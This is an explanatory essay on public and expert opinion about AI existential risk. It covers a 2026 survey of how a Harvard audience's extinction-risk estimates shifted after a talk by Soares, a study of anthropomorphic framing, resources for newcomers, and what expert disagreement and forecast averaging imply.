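In March 2026 Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human text. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed.

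About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after answers to an anonymous survey for 89 of them. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

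The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change because the median could only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
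| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had known nothing about the arguments. People with little prior knowledge changed their views most, and their confidence in their answers also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. The reversal among the self-described experts is based on only two people, so it could easily be chance. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

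Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend such an event are not typical, and that some may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. The audience's initial median was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that machine-learning researchers gave in response to similar wording in 2023, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Soares was also the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. The study had no comparison group, and because the second survey came straight after the event, nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

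Hearing the case for danger may not raise people's estimates permanently. If it did, people who already knew the arguments well should have given higher estimates before the event than people who knew little, but they didn't. Perhaps the effect fades, or people who keep reading also find good counterarguments. Or perhaps the newcomers came only because they were already worried, which would have hidden a real difference.

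The study is good evidence that an hour with a persuasive advocate can change newcomers' opinions, but only weak evidence about whether the change was in the right direction. A similar event with Narayanan as the speaker would help to show this. If he reduced newcomers' worry as much as the advocate in the study increased it, their opinions would depend largely on whom they heard first.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is better designed to separate such effects. Participants answer questions before and after reading one of five packets of articles about AI. Four describe an AI system with or without human-like language, and the fifth, called "Doomsday", emphasises severe risks to society. Comparing readers of different packets helps to separate the effect of the content from the effect of answering the same survey twice. None of the packets is meant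 to argue that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated, so one by sceptics would be a useful addition.

### Help for newcomers

Newcomers can get help from question threads, introductory courses and official reports. Forum users sometimes open threads where anyone can ask basic questions about AI safety. These threads are most useful for resolving a particular confusion, such as why a company could not just switch off a dangerous system. Several people may answer and correct one another, which shows the newcomer disagreements that a polished article might leave out. But most of those who answer are regular users of the forum, so ten similar answers may be little stronger evidence than one, and critics who dislike the forum will be absent.

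Courses give newcomers an order in which to learn ideas, which a forum thread cannot do, and show which ideas depend on others. Some course materials, such as CeSIA's textbook, also describe researchers' doubts about one another's agendas. But course designers choose which critics students read, and many organisers want to recruit people to the field. A syllabus that includes critics' own writing prepares students better than one that includes only safety researchers' replies to them, because students can then judge whether the replies address what the critics said.

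The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records where experts differ, which makes it a useful check on a course or forum that presents one camp's opinion as settled. It shows how wide the range of expert opinion is, but not which position has the better reasons. To judge that, a newcomer still has to read exchanges like the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano, in which an informed opponent challenges each side's claims. Arb Research's yearly review can then help with the narrower question of what each research agenda assumes.

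### What the disagreement itself implies

A newcomer who cannot tell which experts are right may try to learn something from their disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares think it shows that AI is an immature science. By contrast, they write, nearly all Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic. In most fields immaturity is reassuring because it limits what people can build. Physicists who still argued about the nature of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is different because companies "grow" systems by training them, and can make them more powerful every year without understanding how they work.

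Such deep disagreement would be unusual in a mature field, but the comparison with nuclear war is too simple. Scientists could agree about the danger of thermonuclear weapons because people design them to destroy cities. AI safety researchers are arguing about whether a chatbot could end civilisation without anyone designing it to, and some of their dispute also concerns politics and values.

Inferring danger from the field's immaturity is harder. If people understood AI equally badly in two worlds, one where present methods lead to disaster and one where they turn out to be harmless, researchers would probably argue about as much in both. A newcomer can therefore learn almost nothing from their arguing about which world this is. Immaturity becomes alarming if companies are building very powerful systems anyway, and a newcomer has to assess separately whether they are. Yudkowsky and Soares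 accept that disagreement alone does not prove their thesis. Their more modest claim, that disagreement is no evidence that things are fine, is sound.

The field's immaturity counts against the pessimists' confidence. If nobody understands how AI systems acquire goals, it is hard to be nearly certain that those goals will be deadly. The pessimists' best reply is that survival requires many things to go right, so ignorance favours pessimism, but sceptics dispute this.

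Sceptics can draw the opposite conclusion, that an argument probably has a flaw if it has failed to persuade so many well-informed people. This inference depends on whether those people have examined the argument. Most of the experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so any lack of concern among them is weak evidence against arguments that rely on it. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration provide better evidence, because they studied the case for danger for weeks and hardly changed their estimates. But the concerned group had also examined the sceptics' arguments without being persuaded, so the same inference counts against those arguments too.

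A newcomer who found the two groups equally credible would therefore end up somewhere between them. At the start of that study, the concerned group's median was 25 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.1 per cent. The simple average is about 12.6 per cent, but averaging the odds by taking the square root of their product gives only 1.8 per cent. Forecasting experts use both methods, though the results here differ sevenfold. Simple averaging can give too much influence to whoever makes the most alarming claim, so the newcomer has to consider how much credibility each group has earned. But to get a weighted average below 1 per cent, they would have to give the concerned group less than 4 per cent of the weight, and expert disagreement alone cannot justify such an uneven split.
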